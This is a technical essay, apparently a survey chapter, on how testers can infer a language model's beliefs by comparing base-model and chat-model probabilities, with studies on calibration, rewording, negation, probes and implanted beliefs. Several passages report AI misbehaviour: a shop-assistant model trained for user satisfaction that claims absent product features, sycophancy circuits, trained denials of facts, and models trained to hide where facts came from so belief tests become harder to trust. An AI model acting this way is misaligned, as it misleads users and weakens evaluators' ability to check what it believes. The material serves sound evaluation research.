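Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain why a base model's probabilities are better candidates for beliefs than a chat model's. Suppose that on a large group of questions a base model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, but the answer is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss for choosing between that answer and all the others is

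−(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) = 0.696

If the model lowered the probability to 60% on these questions, the loss would fall to 0.673. The model could do this by multiplying the probability of every wording of its favourite answer by 0.64 and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Training minimizes the loss, so it should already have made this simple correction, and a base model that has finished training should have no error of this kind left.

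The correction multiplies probabilities by a factor, as the reward tilt does, but its factor depends on how often the model is right, while the reward tilt's depends on what raters like. Preference training does not minimize the prediction loss, so nothing in it removes a mismatch between probability and accuracy.

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss. The argument also depends on the assumption that training leaves no easily learned improvement unused, which has only partial theoretical support. This is plausible for language models because developers watch the loss on new text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training after that point because they care about accuracy, and their models can end up badly overconfident.

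The argument also requires the model to estimate, before it starts writing, roughly how likely it is to give each answer. A model writes one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely it has to lower the probability of the first word of every reply that would name Paris, including the "The" in "The capital is Paris". It can do this for a short factual answer, but it cannot predict the result of a long calculation in advance, so the argument no longer predicts calibration there.

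### The test on base and tuned models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two of factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). Each model was either a base or a chat version and answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after reasoning step by step, which made six configurations.

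For each question, they put five solved examples in the prompt and sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1. A program or another language model grouped the replies by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same answer. They took the share of replies giving the most common answer as the model's confidence and compared it with how often that answer was right.

| Version | Word or phrase | Full sentence | Reasoning first (mathematics only) |
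|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Reliably calibrated | Reliably calibrated | Underconfident |
| Chat | Often overconfident | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Only the base models that answered directly were reliably calibrated. Even those with a billion parameters or fewer did well, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated. When base models reasoned first on GSM8K, the most common answer among the 50 replies was nearly always right, but far fewer than 50 replies gave it. A tester who wants meaningful probabilities from a base model should therefore have it answer directly, even though reasoning would raise its accuracy.

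The researchers also compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and the one with only supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the version that had also gone through DPO. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as the original training. It also fits the drop in calibration in GPT-4 and in the 15 chat models that Plaut and colleagues tested. But one comparison can't show that supervised fine-tuning is always harmless.

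These results come from written answers, whereas a multiple-choice test is scored from the probabilities of letters. Nakkiran and colleagues treat letters as a special case in which the whole answer is one token, and rely on earlier studies that found base models calibrated in that case.

A more serious limit is that calibration is an average over many questions. Suppose a base model gives every answer it chooses a probability of 80%, and is right on 80% of 900 ordinary questions but only 45% of 100 sensitive ones. Overall it is right 76.5% of the time, so it looks almost calibrated, yet its probabilities are 35 points too high on the sensitive questions, which are the ones the tester cares about. The tester should check calibration separately on those questions, if there are enough of them.

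### How much the wording of the question matters

If a model's probabilities reflected its beliefs, rewording a question would not change them. Keeling and Street objected that rewording does change them. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured how much rewording matters for the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They used 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google.

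They collected 12 replies to each question, either all to the same wording or spread over several paraphrases, such as different ways of asking which British prime minister followed Arthur Balfour. They then used how much the 12 replies varied to predict whether the model's answer was right. The table shows how often the replies varied less for a right answer than for a wrong one, so 50% would mean that the variation gave no information.

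| Questions | Replies | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 12 to one wording | 87.5% | 79.2% |
| TriviaQA | 2 to each of six wordings | 88.1% | 83.6% |
| Natural Questions | 12 to one wording | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| Natural Questions | 2 to each of six wordings | 77.9% | 73.1% |

Asking the base model in six wordings hardly improved the prediction, so one wording gave most of the available information about its uncertainty. The chat model's uncertainty became more informative with more wordings but was still less informative than the base model's.

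Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation came from differences between wordings. With two wordings of each question, the share was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 25.5% and 32.1% on Natural Questions. They conclude that the base model generalizes well from the words of a question to its meaning, and that later training may have made the chat model depend more on the exact words. But they estimate that the share would be about 17% for a model unaffected by wording, so the base model was also sensitive to it. With six wordings, the gap between the two models shrank to about one percentage point. The study covers only one pair of small models from 2023, and it sampled replies at a temperature of 0.6, which distorts both models' probabilities. Scoring the base model reduces the effect of wording but doesn't remove it, so a careful tester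 will still word a sample of questions in two or three ways.

### Does the chat model still hold what the base model held?

The reward tilt doesn't change the ratio between two options with equal rewards, but this doesn't show what happens inside a real network. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activity of base models, versions fine-tuned on examples, and fully trained chat models. They studied knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

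To find where a model stores a fact, researchers gave it a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and recorded its internal activity at each token and layer. They then gave it a false statement that differed only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activity with the activity from the true statement, one token and layer at a time. If a replacement pushed the model's answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", the activity at that token and layer helped store the fact.

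The resulting maps were almost the same for the base and chat versions of Llama, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across seven sets of statements. The researchers set the weaker effects to zero before comparing the maps, so the correlations cover only the places with the strongest effects. When they copied activity from the base model into the chat model, it nearly always worked there as well, but copying in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that a chat model keeps using the base model's representations of facts and also develops new ones.

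For truthfulness, they subtracted a model's average activity on false statements from its average on true ones. This difference, the model's truth direction, lets a simple classifier tell true statements from false ones. A classifier built from the base Llama worked almost as well on the chat version as one built from the chat version itself. On statements about cities, the base model's classifier was right 95.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for the chat model's. In the worst of six sets of statements, it did 2.3 points worse. Adding the base model's truth direction to the chat model's activity also switched the chat model's answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the chat model's own direction.

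Refusal was different. The chat version of Llama refused 98 of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the direction associated with refusal from its activity, it refused only one. When they instead removed the refusal direction found in the base model, the chat model still refused 95. This suggests that training builds much of the refusal behaviour anew but leaves the model's representation of true and false largely in place, as base-model scoring requires.

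The researchers could not explain the change in confidence. They examined entropy neurons, which scale all the token scores up or down much as temperature does, and found largely the same ones in base and chat models. It is therefore safer to carry over the base model's ranking of the options to the chat model than its probabilities, though nobody has yet shown that training changed only the model's confidence.

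Du and colleagues used simple statements about topics such as cities, inventors and translations. They got the same result with facts taken from the fine-tuning examples, but developers have no reason to train a model to get facts like these wrong. For Xinjiang or Tiananmen Square, where a developer may want a different answer, the carry-over is still an assumption. Other research suggests that training can change what influences an answer without changing how the model retrieves the fact. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that contribute most to retrieving an answer had almost the same effect before and after tuning, but tuning strengthened the parts that carry a user's stated opinion into the answer.

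A network can also retain information that it has stopped using. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on artificial sequences for which they could calculate an ideal predictor's exact beliefs, then trained them further with rewards that depended on only part of those beliefs. After supervised fine-tuning, a simple classifier could recover the part reflected in next-token prediction almost as well as before, but the networks' choices responded to the unrewarded information only 15% as strongly. Reinforcement learning with a strong divergence penalty kept the response at full strength. Without the penalty, the networks settled on a single answer among those that earned the same reward, regardless of which one the stored information favoured. The information disappeared almost completely only when the researchers trained the networks for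 ten times as long under pressure that shrank their weights.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in open language models and noted that most current recipes for reinforcement learning leave the penalty out. In such a model, the base score may correctly show that the network contains a fact that no longer affects any of its answers. It is debatable whether the chat model still believes that fact. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers a belief from a model's answers to many questions, would not find such a belief.

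A base model may also fail to use what it represents. Laubrock trained classifiers on the internal activity of six base models, and the classifiers could tell almost perfectly whether negated statements such as "The city of X is not in Y" were true. Several of the models still answered badly when asked directly, and later training fixed this. A test with many questions like "Which of these is not…" can therefore make a base model look more ignorant than it is, and the tester should report those questions separately. But tuned models did worse than their base versions in 14 of 18 comparisons when judging whether a person or an AI had written a text, and in the two model families that Laubrock traced most closely, the change came mostly during supervised fine-tuning.

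### Common misconceptions

When a false belief is popular, a model that predicts text well can end up repeating it. Lin and colleagues use the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that the training text makes likely. They asked GPT-3 models of four sizes what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest replied only "You smash a mirror", and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

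Larger models also did worse on TruthfulQA as a whole, and the largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. The way Lin and colleagues chose their questions could have caused this, since for about half of the test they dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly. They give several reasons to think that imitation was the main cause. The trend also appeared in GPT-Neo/J, which they had not used for filtering. Rewording the questions did not change the result. When they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, as they do on most tests.

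The decline with size was measured on models from 2021, so it is weak evidence about current chat models. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison, tuning nearly tripled Llama 2 7B's score for written answers on this test but hardly changed its full-answer score, which shows how far base and chat models can differ. Nakkiran and colleagues also would not expect a base model to be calibrated on TruthfulQA, because the test's questions differ systematically from the text used to train models.

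For popular myths, a chat model's written answer may be better evidence of what it treats as true than the base model's probabilities. Prompting the base model to be careful doesn't solve the problem. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the prompt changed how often GPT-3 was truthful but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the additional truthful replies were uninformative. Including several debunked myths among the solved examples is also risky, because the base model may learn to choose whichever option sounds least popular.

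### Facts from later training

A chat model can know things that its base model does not. Supervised fine-tuning examples may contain facts that are new to the model, and Du and colleagues' failed attempts to copy activity back into the base model suggest that tuning creates new representations. Even if the base model ranks a false option first, the chat model may have learned the true one during tuning. A base score is therefore better evidence that the chat model knows a fact than that it doesn't.

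Even a small amount of correct fine-tuning data can make a model's answers worse on other kinds of text. Laubrock added 2,000 correct judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a news article to a model's fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but on short chat messages it tended to mistake human writing for AI writing and vice versa. Its internal representation of the texts had barely changed.

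### Chatbot text in the base model's training data

Even without chat training, a base model can learn to predict refusals that appear in its training text. Much of the web text that developers now use dates from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it includes chatbot conversations that people have posted, including refusals.

Du and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on text up to the end of 2023, refused 21 of 100 harmful requests. Chatbot text is a likely source of these refusals, but people also decline such requests, and the researchers counted any reply that opened with a phrase like "I can't" or "I am sorry". Whatever the source, a tester should measure the probability of refusal phrases in the base model too, and check it for slanted answers. If a developer's training text includes many chatbot replies that follow an official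 account, the base model may prefer that account before any preference training. This is another possible explanation for Qwen3-8B-Base's preference for some false political statements.

Developers rarely publish enough to show whether a base model saw the test questions in training. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documents for 41 base-model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria for disclosing how the developer trained the model. Only three releases met the criterion for describing what kinds of text the data contained. None met the criterion for reporting overlap between training data and tests, so an outsider can't tell whether any of these models memorized the answers. Disclosure scores fell in 11 of 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six.

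Fully open models are the exception. Islam and Zaman found that all 14 fully open releases in their sample gave enough access for others to reproduce the training data. For those models, a tester can search that data for refusal phrases, chatbot conversations and the test's own questions.

### Which base models a tester can get

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range of release policies. Developers of closed models keep the weights private, developers of open-weight models let anyone download them, and developers of fully open models also publish the training data and code. Testers can't score the base version of a closed model, which rules out the commercial Claude and Gemini models. They can score the base version of an open-weight chat model only if the developer has released the base weights too.

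*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) studied whether later training makes models invent more references. It avoided closed models because, without their base versions, the effect of training can't be separated from every other difference between models. The study used two sizes of Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1, and OLMo 2 13B. For each, anyone can download the base model and the versions after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

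The Swiss-led project behind *Apertus 1.5* (2026) likewise publishes its 8B base model and a version for each later stage. A tester can score every version in such a series on the same questions and see at which stage an answer changed. Islam and Zaman's list of 41 releases, found by 29 August 2026, includes many more base models, among them versions of Qwen, Llama, Gemma, DeepSeek and Mistral. The list is a selection, so it doesn't show what share of chat models have a public base version.

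For a closed model, a tester could score open base models from other developers instead. If they all rank the true answer first, the fact is probably common in public text, and the closed model has probably seen it too. Their probabilities don't apply to the closed model, because it learned from different data.

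## Telling a dispreferred answer from a disbelieved one

Scoring methods differ in which effects of training they detect, so a tester can run several on the same questions and use the disagreements to narrow down why a true option scored low. In the table below, "true" means that the method ranks the true option first, or that the written reply gives it. The base score comes from the base model, and the other three come from the chat model.

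| Base score | Letter score | Full-answer score | Written answer | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False, and varies between replies | Ignorance |
| True | True | False | True | Style effect on the wording of an option |
| True | False | True | True | Style effect on the start of the reply |
| True | True | True or false | Refuses | Refusal |
| True | True | False | Same false answer nearly every time | Trained falsehood |
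| False | True | True | True | Knowledge gained later |
| True | False | False | Same false answer nearly every time | Undecided |
| False | False | False | Same false answer nearly every time | Undecided |

A model can guess the right answer to a single question, so the tester should apply the table to a group of similar questions.

If only the base model favours the truth, the chat model may have come to believe the falsehood, or training may have taught it to state the falsehood so thoroughly that it also chooses the matching letter. If every score favours the same false answer, the model may have learned a misconception from its training text, or the base model may have seen many chatbot replies that gave the approved account. The "knowledge gained later" pattern can also appear when the base model repeats a popular myth. For a closed model there is no base score, so the two undecided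 rows become one.

### Comparing probabilities before and after training

A tester with the option probabilities from both models can measure how much each option gained or lost. In the three-option example, the log-ratios of new to old probability recovered the raters' rewards, which exceeded the true answer's reward by 0.2β for the false answer and 2.5β for "I have no comment".

The tester can then leave out "I have no comment" and rescale the other two probabilities. The true answer returns to first place with about 62%, compared with 67% in the base model. Most of its fall from 0.60 to 0.275 therefore happened because probability moved to "I have no comment", which makes no claim about the facts. Only the five-point difference between the rescaled figures reflects the raters' slight preference for the false answer.

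However, a real change of belief could produce the same numbers. Bayes' rule says that someone who learns new evidence should multiply the probability of each hypothesis by how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. This is the same operation as the reward tilt, with evidence in place of reward. If later training contained evidence 1.22 times as likely under the false answer as under the true one, a model that updated correctly would also move from 67% to 62%. The rise of "I have no comment" could likewise come from the model learning that its answers on this topic are often wrong.

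The same holds when the chat model reverses the base model's ranking. Suppose the base model gives the true answer twice the probability of the false one, and the chat model gives the false answer four times the probability of the true one. The odds have changed by a factor of 8. A reward gap of 2.1β could cause this, and so could evidence 8 times as likely if the false answer is correct. Subtracting the base model's log-odds for the false answer from the chat model's gives 2.1 in both cases.

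Training on false text can make a model rank a false answer above the true one, without any raters. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the training of four Qwen2.5 models on text about 52 well-established facts, some of it giving a false answer, such as Marseille as the capital of France. They define belief as the difference between the log-likelihoods of the true and false answers. The models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time when a tenth of the statements were false, 27–33% when half were, and over 55% when nine-tenths or more were. Their internal preference usually flipped abruptly after a long period of stability. Copying activity from the original model into the altered one restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8% of cases.

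This experiment trained the model only to predict text, so the flipped score is better explained by a falsehood the model learned than by a preference against the correct answer. A tester who saw only the two sets of probabilities could not have known which explanation was more likely.

### What the two readings predict

A low score for the true option can mean that the model disbelieves it, that training has made its wording unlikely, or that training has taught the model to deny a claim it still believes. To tell these explanations apart, the tester has to change the task so that the result depends on which one is true. The table lists the expected results of four tests.

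| Test | Model disbelieves the true option | Training disfavours its wording | Training teaches the model to deny it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the options | False option keeps winning | Winner changes with the wording | False option keeps winning |
| Ask which statement is false | Picks the true option | Avoids the true option again | Usually picks the true option |
| Ask whether a statement is correct | Rejects the true statement | Accepts it | May accept it |
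| Set a task that depends on the fact | Acts on the falsehood | Acts on the truth | May act on the truth |

Rewording and negation can show that a low score comes from wording, but they cannot distinguish a trained denial from disbelief. Only tasks in which the model judges statements or acts on the fact might do that, and only if the training did not also affect its responses in those tasks.

### Rewording the options

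Counting how often rewording changes the winner, as in the check for trained style, detects wording effects. With the base model's probabilities, the tester can also see whether the shift from base to chat model depends on the wording or the claim. Suppose a chat model ranks "It probably passes through your body" below "It stays in your stomach for seven years", although its base model ranked them the other way round. Only the true option is hedged, so raters may have disliked the hedging, or the model may have come to believe the myth. To separate these explanations, the tester adds a confident version of the true option and a hedged version of the false one, and computes all four log-ratios. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the original gap is 0.8, with the lowest value in each column set to zero.

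| Option | If raters prefer confident wording | If the model now believes the myth |
|---|---|---|
| True, hedged | 0 | 0 |
| True, confident | 0.8 | 0 |
| False, hedged | 0 | 0.8 |
| False, confident | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The gap between the original two options, the hedged true one and the confident false one, is the same in both columns, so the tester needs the two added options to distinguish the readings. Real results will be a mixture of the two readings, and the tester needs dozens of questions because the log-ratio of any one sentence is noisy.

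### Asking which statement is false

Suppose a tester shows the model two statements, one true and one false, and asks which is true. Let T be the logarithm of the odds with which the model names the true statement. These odds depend on e, how strongly the model takes that statement to be the true one, and on d, how readily it produces the statement's wording whatever the question:

T = e + d

If the tester asks which statement is false, the effect of the model's belief changes sign, but the effect of the wording does not:

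F = −e + d

So e = (T − F)/2 and d = (T + F)/2. Suppose the model picks the true statement only 35% of the time when asked which statement is true, so T is about −0.6. If it picks the same statement 65% of the time when asked which is false, F is about 0.6, so e is −0.6 and d is 0. In that case the model disbelieves the statement. If it picks the statement only 3% of the time when asked which is false, F is about −3.4, so e is 1.4 and d is −2. In that case the model takes the statement to be true with odds of about 4 to 1 but avoids producing it.

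The calculation works only if the model understands "false" as well as "true". *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) tested pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation, covering facts, logic and images, and found that open and commercial models often failed to change their answers. Models also tended to give one particular answer under negation, and changed their answers less often when they had to reject that answer. If a model ignores the word "false", it will name the same statement both times, and the formula will produce a strong wording effect that does not exist. The tester should therefore run the negated question on ordinary facts first. If the model fails to switch on 30% of them, a similar rate on sensitive questions is not evidence of dispreference.

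*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) points out that a negated question such as "Is it not probable that…?" can also sound like a request to agree. To address this, it uses "Is it true that…?" and "Is it false that…?" as matched openings.

A model trained to deny a claim will call it false when asked, so its e will be negative whether or not it disbelieves the claim. The negation test can therefore rule out disbelief but can't establish it.

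### Asking the model to judge an answer

Training a model on what to say may have less effect on how it judges someone else's statements, as with the Qwen models that recognised many of their own falsehoods. The tester shows the chat model each option separately, preferably in the user's turn, asks whether it is correct, and ranks the options by the probability of "yes" relative to "no". If the true option ranks first here but not under full-answer scoring, the model probably recognises the correct answer but tends not to produce it.

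That pattern is common even where training gave the model no reason to avoid the answer. Researchers call it the generator-validator gap, and *RankAlign* (2025) measures it as the correlation, across many candidate answers, between the log-odds of producing an answer and the log-odds of saying "yes" to it. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) gives two causes that don't involve avoidance. "Heart attack" is more common than its medical name, so a model should produce it more often while accepting both. A question may have several right answers, such as helium and oganesson, and a model is unlikely to produce them equally often. Some wrong answers get high production scores because they are short, generic and close to the wording of the prompt.

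Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much of a model's knowledge its production scores can miss. They asked three chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters roughly 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every answer in several ways. They then counted how often a right answer scored above a wrong one.

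Asking the model whether each answer was true gave a better ranking than the answers' likelihoods did, with or without a correction for length, for every model and question type. A probe trained on the models' internal activity did better still. On average, it measured 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities (57% more for Gemma and 14% more for Llama). On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 tries.

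One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a likelihood of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When the researchers asked whether each answer was correct, "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" tied at 0.980. The probe scored "Volvo Buses" highest, at 0.465, and every BMW answer below 0.07. Raters presumably have no preference between bus makers, so a true answer can score far below a false one without being disbelieved or dispreferred. The model may only be bad at retrieving it.

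The "ignorance" row of the table is provisional, because all four scores can miss a fact that the network encodes. Also, a gap between judging and producing answers is evidence of dispreference only if it is larger on sensitive questions than on ordinary ones.

A probe doesn't measure exactly what the model believes either. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) object in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that training probes on labelled answers brings in outside information. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test questions out of the probe's training data, but both sets contained the same four types of question. A tester can reduce the problem by training the probe on one kind of simple statement and applying it to another, as Du and colleagues did for their truth direction.

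### Giving the model something to decide

A model that takes an answer to be true should act on it even in a task where nobody asks for the answer. Smolin and Wilder, whose method infers one hidden belief from many responses, used decisions that a tester can copy. They phrased the same choice in three ways:

- Act if the probability of the event is above 1/(r + 1).
- Accept a bet that gains r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.
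- Choose when missing the event costs r times as much as a false alarm.

With r = 2, all three call for action if the probability is above one third. In the three-option example, if training only made the model reluctant to give the true answer, it still believes that answer with probability 0.60 and should accept a bet on it at r = 2. If its belief really fell to 0.275, it should decline. Any r between about 0.7 and 2.6 separates the two cases, but at r = 4 the model should accept in both. The tester therefore has to choose the odds based on the two probabilities being compared.

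Smolin and Wilder found that the strongest models followed the instructions almost exactly in all three phrasings. Weaker models were inconsistent and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to act on a stated threshold, so a declined bet from one of them is weak evidence of disbelief. For the strongest models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other responses combined, though only on subjects that training had presumably given them no reason to avoid.

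Yamin and colleagues test whether a model's stated probability leaves out something the model knows. They ask for the probability in one conversation and for a decision in another, so that the first answer can't influence the second. If the stated probability reflects everything the model knows about a claim, its decisions should not help predict which claims are true among those given the same probability. Suppose a model gives 200 claims a probability of 30%, and 60 of them are true. In separate conversations, it acts as if the claim were true for 50 of the 60 true claims and 14 of the 140 false ones. Its decisions help separate the true claims from the false ones even though it gave them all the same probability, so it knew more than it stated.

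Yamin and colleagues found such leftover information in the models' decisions on diagnosis tasks from four areas of medicine, though only a little for the strongest models. The test allows for a model that chooses imperfectly because it balances the payoff of an action against a penalty for departing from its default behaviour, as in preference training.

Their framework also shows the limit of every behavioural test. They assume that a model's preferences depend on the action and the true state of the world, not on the particular input. Without this assumption, any behaviour would be consistent with any belief, since the model might simply prefer that action on that input. But a trained denial of one historical event is a preference tied to particular inputs. If the training affects every task that involves the event, the model will behave exactly like one that does not believe the event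 happened.

### What an implanted belief looks like

Researchers have deliberately produced real or near-real changes in models' beliefs, which testers can use for comparison. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B accept 24 false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. Their methods included a persuasive prompt and further training on thousands of invented articles and textbook pages that treated the false fact as true.

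Researchers gave models false facts through prompts or training, then set them tasks that never asked about those facts, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules in a commercial bakery, or estimating its maintenance budget. They also told the models that someone had trained them on a falsehood, asked them to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against it. Both the prompted and the trained models used the false facts in the indirect tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned them, while the trained ones mostly defended them.

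Acting on a falsehood isn't enough to show belief, because the prompted model did that too. A tester should also use the challenges, and expect some beliefs to remain unclear. For example, Slocum and colleagues trained one model to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. It used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

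A model that gives way under challenge may still have believed its answer. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, used probes to estimate how probable 12 chat models took a claim to be, and how often it stayed probable enough to count as a belief when combined with other claims the model did not reject. In 83.3% of model-topic combinations, less stable beliefs moved more under repeated challenge than equally probable but more stable ones. Beliefs about which country a city is in were more stable than beliefs about what a drug treats. A tester should therefore compare a sensitive claim with ordinary claims of similar difficulty, rather than with an easy one such as the location of Paris.

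Training can also make a test for belief unreliable. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained models to treat any fact in a marked part of the prompt as their own knowledge. After training on 10,000 facts, Qwen3-8B acted on new ones without mentioning the prompt 86% of the time on simple questions, up from 9%. Rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt raised the rate further on other tests, but the researchers warn that it also made those tests harder to trust. A developer who rewards a model for consistently giving the approved account creates the same problem, because testers look for consistency as a sign of belief.

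Sutradhar and Roger therefore also checked the model's internal activity for words such as "false" and "wrong" while it answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact in its prompt. In the trained model, the internal activity for a false fact looked like that for a true one.

### Claims that drift from beliefs

Some published studies infer beliefs from a chat model's probabilities. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied whether training for user satisfaction makes models indifferent to the truth. A simulated shop assistant had notes on the features of three products, and a customer asked for a particular feature. In 3,600 scenarios, the notes listed that feature for the cheapest product as present, as absent, or not at all.

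After the training, Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature in 67.9% of the cases where the notes listed it as absent, up from 11.8% before. Where the notes didn't mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

To test whether the model still knew the truth, the researchers asked what it believed about the feature, with the options "1) Yes" and "2) No", and used the probability of the first token as its internal belief. They used another question to record what the assistant had claimed. Their index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim, so it is near 1 when claims are nearly unrelated to beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model becomes less committed to reporting the truth, more than it becomes confused about it.

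The design controls for knowledge unusually well, because the facts are in the prompt and the scenarios are the same before and after training. The rise in false claims doesn't depend on any measure of belief, but the conclusion that beliefs didn't change relies on letter scoring (here with digits) of the trained model. The training rewarded positive statements about products, such as "Yes". If it also raised the probability of "Yes" in the belief question, the measured beliefs moved towards the claims, and the index understates the drift. If it raised that probability more for some products than for others, the added noise could raise the index.

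The belief question also had no option for a missing feature, while the claim question had one for uncertainty. When the notes didn't mention the feature, an honest model had to choose between two unsupported answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Adding "not specified" to the belief question would fix the mismatch. Asking the model to make a decision, such as whether to list the product in a catalogue that fines the shop for each missing feature, would test what that fix leaves unresolved.

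### Beliefs inferred from likelihoods

In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (October 2026) compare likelihoods before and after training, as in the log-ratio diagnostic. They trained ten chat models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on about 340 reactions, all written from one belief about oneself, such as being incapable, or from its opposite, being capable. There were six beliefs in all.

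They then presented 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief, and counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice. The share of choices matching the trained belief rose from 16.7% by 14 to 24 percentage points on kinds of questions that were not in the training.

The study rules out several simpler explanations. Versions trained on neutral reactions to the same events did not show the shift, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause it. None of the 576 test replies appeared word for word in the training text, and removing the most similar items changed the result by at most 2.2 points in the six models checked. The shift also wasn't just a general move toward gloomier or more cheerful answers. Among choices with the same tone as the trained belief, 46–52% matched that belief, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

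In a further check on Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers subtracted the score each reply got after the prompt "Say something", which is close to the correction Holtzman and colleagues proposed. The shift fell from over 20 points to 6.1, and the share of matching choices fell to 35.9%, close to chance. So most of the original shift was a change in how readily the model produced such sentences after any prompt. Wu and colleagues conclude that the belief doesn't depend on the situation, which is plausible for a belief about oneself, but a trained habit of producing such sentences would give the same result.

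Their better evidence comes from a factual task, in which they added the option "I don't know" to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Without this option, the "incapable" and "capable" versions of a model got about equally many questions right. With it, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did on questions that both had answered correctly. The phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" training replies, so the model was not simply repeating it.

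This is a real case of the three-option example, because training that taught the model nothing about the questions raised the probability of a non-committal option. The result doesn't show whether the model believes it is incapable or has learned to talk as if it does. Describing the belief in the prompt, with no training, reproduced the behavioural effects in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so playing a role can be enough to produce them.

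### What a test report should state

- The exact chat model and base model, the prompt layout, the solved examples, and the words just before the scored position.
- The scoring rule, including any correction for length, and the total probability of the valid options before rescaling.
- The base, letter, full-answer and written scores, with separate figures for sensitive questions, refusals and non-committal options.
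- Which tests the tester used to separate dispreference from disbelief, and how often each gave a misleading result on ordinary questions.
- Which readings the results leave open, including the possibility that training affected the tests themselves.
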